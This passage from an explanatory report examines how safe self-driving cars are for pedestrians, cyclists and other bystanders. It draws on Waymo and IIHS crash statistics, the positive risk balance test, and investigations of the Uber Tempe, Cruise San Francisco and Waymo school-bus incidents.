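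Multiplying scores is also better than adding them if collisions are meant to count heavily. Cao and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two stages of their test, and multiplication agreed best with closed-loop results. They argue that a collision should have a large effect on the final score, which averaging would reduce. The exact weights may matter less than they seem to. When the organisers of the 2024 NAVSIM competition weighted progress, time to collision and comfort equally, the top three entries stayed in the same order.

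These are good arguments for a composite score, but they don't justify using it alone to choose the safest system. A benchmark could list collisions separately for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, with the speed of each impact, and compare progress only among systems whose collision records are about equally good. Someone would still have to decide what "about equally good" means, as with a rulebook.

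Bench2Drive reports both a graded driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes a car completes without any infraction. SparseDriveV2, the top system in Wang and colleagues' comparison, has a driving score of 89 and a success rate of 70%, so it failed to finish or broke a rule on three routes in ten.

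## Are bystanders safer around self-driving cars in practice?

Pedestrians appear to be much safer around Waymo's robotaxis than around human drivers. Cyclists and motorcyclists probably are too, though the evidence for them depends more on which human drivers the comparison uses. Outsiders can't make this comparison for other American operators, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

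### Waymo's own count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It compares this data with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

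Waymo adjusts the human crash figures to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human figure by nearly half.

| Injury crashes involving a | Waymo cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
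|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The intervals here come from a standard calculation for small counts that treats the figure for human drivers as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider. An injury can be minor, and the child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica is presumably among the seven pedestrian cases.

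In the peer-reviewed version of this analysis, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The figures have stayed about the same while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

### The insurers' count

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

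Only five of the 64 crashes involved vulnerable road users. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's rate was 76% lower for pedestrians (one crash) and 60% lower for motorcyclists (one crash), but 19% higher for cyclists (three crashes). All three intervals are consistent with no difference, and the one for cyclists runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce two or three cyclist crashes, so even zero would not have been statistically convincing.

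The two analyses also use very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles. For cyclists, the rates are 0.24 and 0.05. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because IIHS averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where drivers encounter few pedestrians.

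The IIHS rates are a much harsher test. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's 7, 9 and 8. Waymo still does better with every group, but only the pedestrian difference is too large to be explained by chance. The test is probably too harsh, since robotaxis work mostly in busy districts and their operators report slight injuries that human drivers often don't. Still, the pedestrian result holds under a different benchmark, but the 86% figure for cyclists is much less certain than it looks.

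Averages also vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'.

### Passengers, other drivers and empty cars

No published figure covers only injuries to Waymo's passengers. The closest substitute is how often airbags go off in the Waymo car itself, which Waymo puts at 95% below the rate for human drivers. The reduction is 82% for airbags in any vehicle involved. Waymo's cars have had about 80 crashes that set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and an airbag went off in the Waymo car in only about 13 of them.

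So the people inside seem to have gained more than the people in other cars, who are bystanders too. This doesn't mean that Waymo's software puts its passengers first, because a cautious car can avoid hitting others much more easily than it can stop others from hitting it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags of the car behind are the most likely to go off.

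Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about one eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Part of that difference could come from robotaxis braking hard and unexpectedly, causing others to run into them. Jang saw no sign of this, because robotaxis were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stopped in these crashes, but that is weak evidence about how they had braked beforehand.

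Empty cars complicate any comparison of total injuries because they have no passengers to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS studied, 31 involved an empty car. In Jang's sample, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only robotaxis with people aboard are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists largely avoid this problem, because an empty robotaxi can still injure someone on the road.

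Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271 million miles would involve about six fatal crashes, too few to conclude much about pedestrians in particular.

### Is a lower total enough?

Engineers and regulators often judge such records by positive risk balance, the test that an automated system should cause less total harm than human drivers would. Germany's ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated vehicles in 2017. If *h* stands for the harm per mile to each group of people, such as passengers or cyclists, the test requires

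sum of *h*(machine) < sum of *h*(human)

Philip Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a lower total can hide harm shifted onto pedestrians, or harm caused by breaking the law. Suppose human drivers injure 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians over some distance, and self-driving cars injure 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians over the same distance. The self-driving cars would pass a test based on total injuries, which fall from 100 to 70, even though pedestrian injuries rise by a quarter.

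The total works like a graded penalty. A designer or regulator could answer the first half of Koopman's objection with a hard constraint that *h* must not rise for any group. By its own figures, Waymo would meet that constraint for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but those groups are very broad. If human drivers hit a wheelchair user once every 100 million miles, for example, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without hitting one to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Crash counts can't show whether a fleet meets the constraint for groups that small, so a regulator would need other evidence, such as tests with wheelchairs.

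The second half of the objection is about how a fleet reaches its total. A human driver with a clean 30-year record still gets a fine for passing a stopped school bus, even if nobody was hurt. The sum above includes that offence only if a child is hit.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS also say that beating the human average doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The European and UN benchmarks discussed earlier differ on this point. A comparison with careful drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate in the same way.

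The usual reply to these objections is that delaying self-driving cars also leads to deaths. Waymo supports this with modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. By Waymo's count, human drivers would have had about 87 more injury crashes with pedestrians than its cars did over the same 271 million miles. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of state safety officials. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the record of human drivers.

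This is a strong argument against taking a safer fleet off the road because of a single flaw, but it does little to justify leaving the flaw alone, since a company can often correct software while the cars keep running. It also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which outsiders can't check if the company doesn't publish its mileage.

### Tempe: one second without braking

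The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had more than enough time to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in its final report that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

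The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed two restrictions that then came into play:

- For one second after detecting an emergency, the car withheld hard braking. Uber called this "action suppression". It was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over.
- After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently.

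By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid her. The alarm, which the preliminary report had not mentioned, sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, with less than a fifth of the energy (ignoring the time brakes take to build up force). On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, an average pedestrian's risk of death at 17 mph is below 1%.

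The first restriction was a trade-off with some justification. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will eventually cause a crash behind it, and Uber had a person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies. But that person was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash, along with failures in Uber's safety management.

The second restriction is harder to defend because it ignored the benefit of hitting a person more slowly when the car couldn't prevent a collision. The European clauses on mitigation account for this benefit, as do rulebooks that score the energy transferred to a person. Uber later removed the one-second delay.

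### San Francisco: pulling over with someone underneath

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's software misread the impact as a side collision, so it pulled the car over to clear the lane. This is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers its passengers and everyone behind it. But the software had also lost track of the woman, and it moved the car without first confirming that nobody was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month so that they would remain stopped after crashes of this kind.

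The delivery robot in West Hollywood had the opposite fault. It treated stopping as safe and stopped in front of a mobility scooter. But there is good reason for a car that has hit a person and can't locate them to stay still, even if it blocks the lane.

Crash statistics would count this case as one collision, started by another driver, with or without the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for this in 2024. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes.

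### Making way for the school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and elsewhere stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

The cause was a conflict between waiting for school buses and staying out of their way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", a category that includes school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to let it through. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

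By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way. In a rulebook, the same fix would swap the rank of two rules and keep both.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

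No ranking of rules could have prevented that, because the assistant had told the car that the rule didn't apply. A better safeguard would be to require more evidence that the signals are off than that they are on. If the assistant wrongly says they are on, the car waits for perhaps half a minute, but if it wrongly says they are off, the car may drive at a child. The software could have kept the car where it was until a second person or the car's own cameras confirmed that the signals were off.

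On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified in an earlier inquiry took place after the update. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both can be true if later changes solved the problem, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

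Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin that morning, one of them directly behind the Waymo. By the standard of positive risk balance, the robotaxi may have done no worse than the traffic around it. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided to recall the software in 2025. The recall was right because a software fault, unlike one driver's lapse, can recur at every bus stop the fleet passes.

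Tesla faces a similar complaint about school zones, where its robotaxis exceed the speed limit, according to a petition summarised in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The agency began reviewing the petition in October 2026.

### What the outcomes don't reveal about the rules

Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles is one every 39 million miles. We can't tell from this rate whether a car has a hard constraint against hitting people or just a very large penalty for it, because either design could produce it. Even a car with a hard constraint could hit someone if its sensors or assumptions failed. The two designs behave differently only when the car would gain a great deal by accepting a small risk to someone, and crash reports don't list the options the planner rejected.

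In Jang's data, driverless vehicles were stationary in collisions far more often than human-driven cars. When a driverless vehicle and another vehicle heading the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless one was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When the two were crossing paths, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. Passive safety, which guarantees that a vehicle is at rest in any collision, would produce this pattern. So would a heavy penalty for collisions, because the vehicle would learn to stop early. In the IIHS study, 36 of the 64 Waymo cars were moving at impact, so if any of them followed the passive safety rule, its assumptions must have failed often.

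The reports are also incomplete, because operators write them. Jang found that in at least 18% of crashes in which an airbag went off, the written description didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but a language model given only the descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven. Jang attributes this to how operators describe the crashes.

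Companies rarely publish their planners' objectives, so outsiders mostly learn about them when something goes wrong and the law requires an explanation. Waymo's recall reports have disclosed a damage score that was too low for a utility pole, a priority that was too high for freeway hazards, and the misplaced courtesy towards school buses. These disclosures show that Waymo's software scores and ranks some things, but not whether the planner may trade harm to a person against anything else. Investigators could describe Uber's braking logic to a tenth of a second, but only because they had examined the system after a death.

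A regulator could ask for this information without waiting for a crash. The most useful records would be near misses in which the car had a faster option that was riskier for people outside the car, along with the planner's score for each option. The regulator would learn more about how a company ranks bystanders from a few thousand of these records than from crash counts over another 100 million miles.
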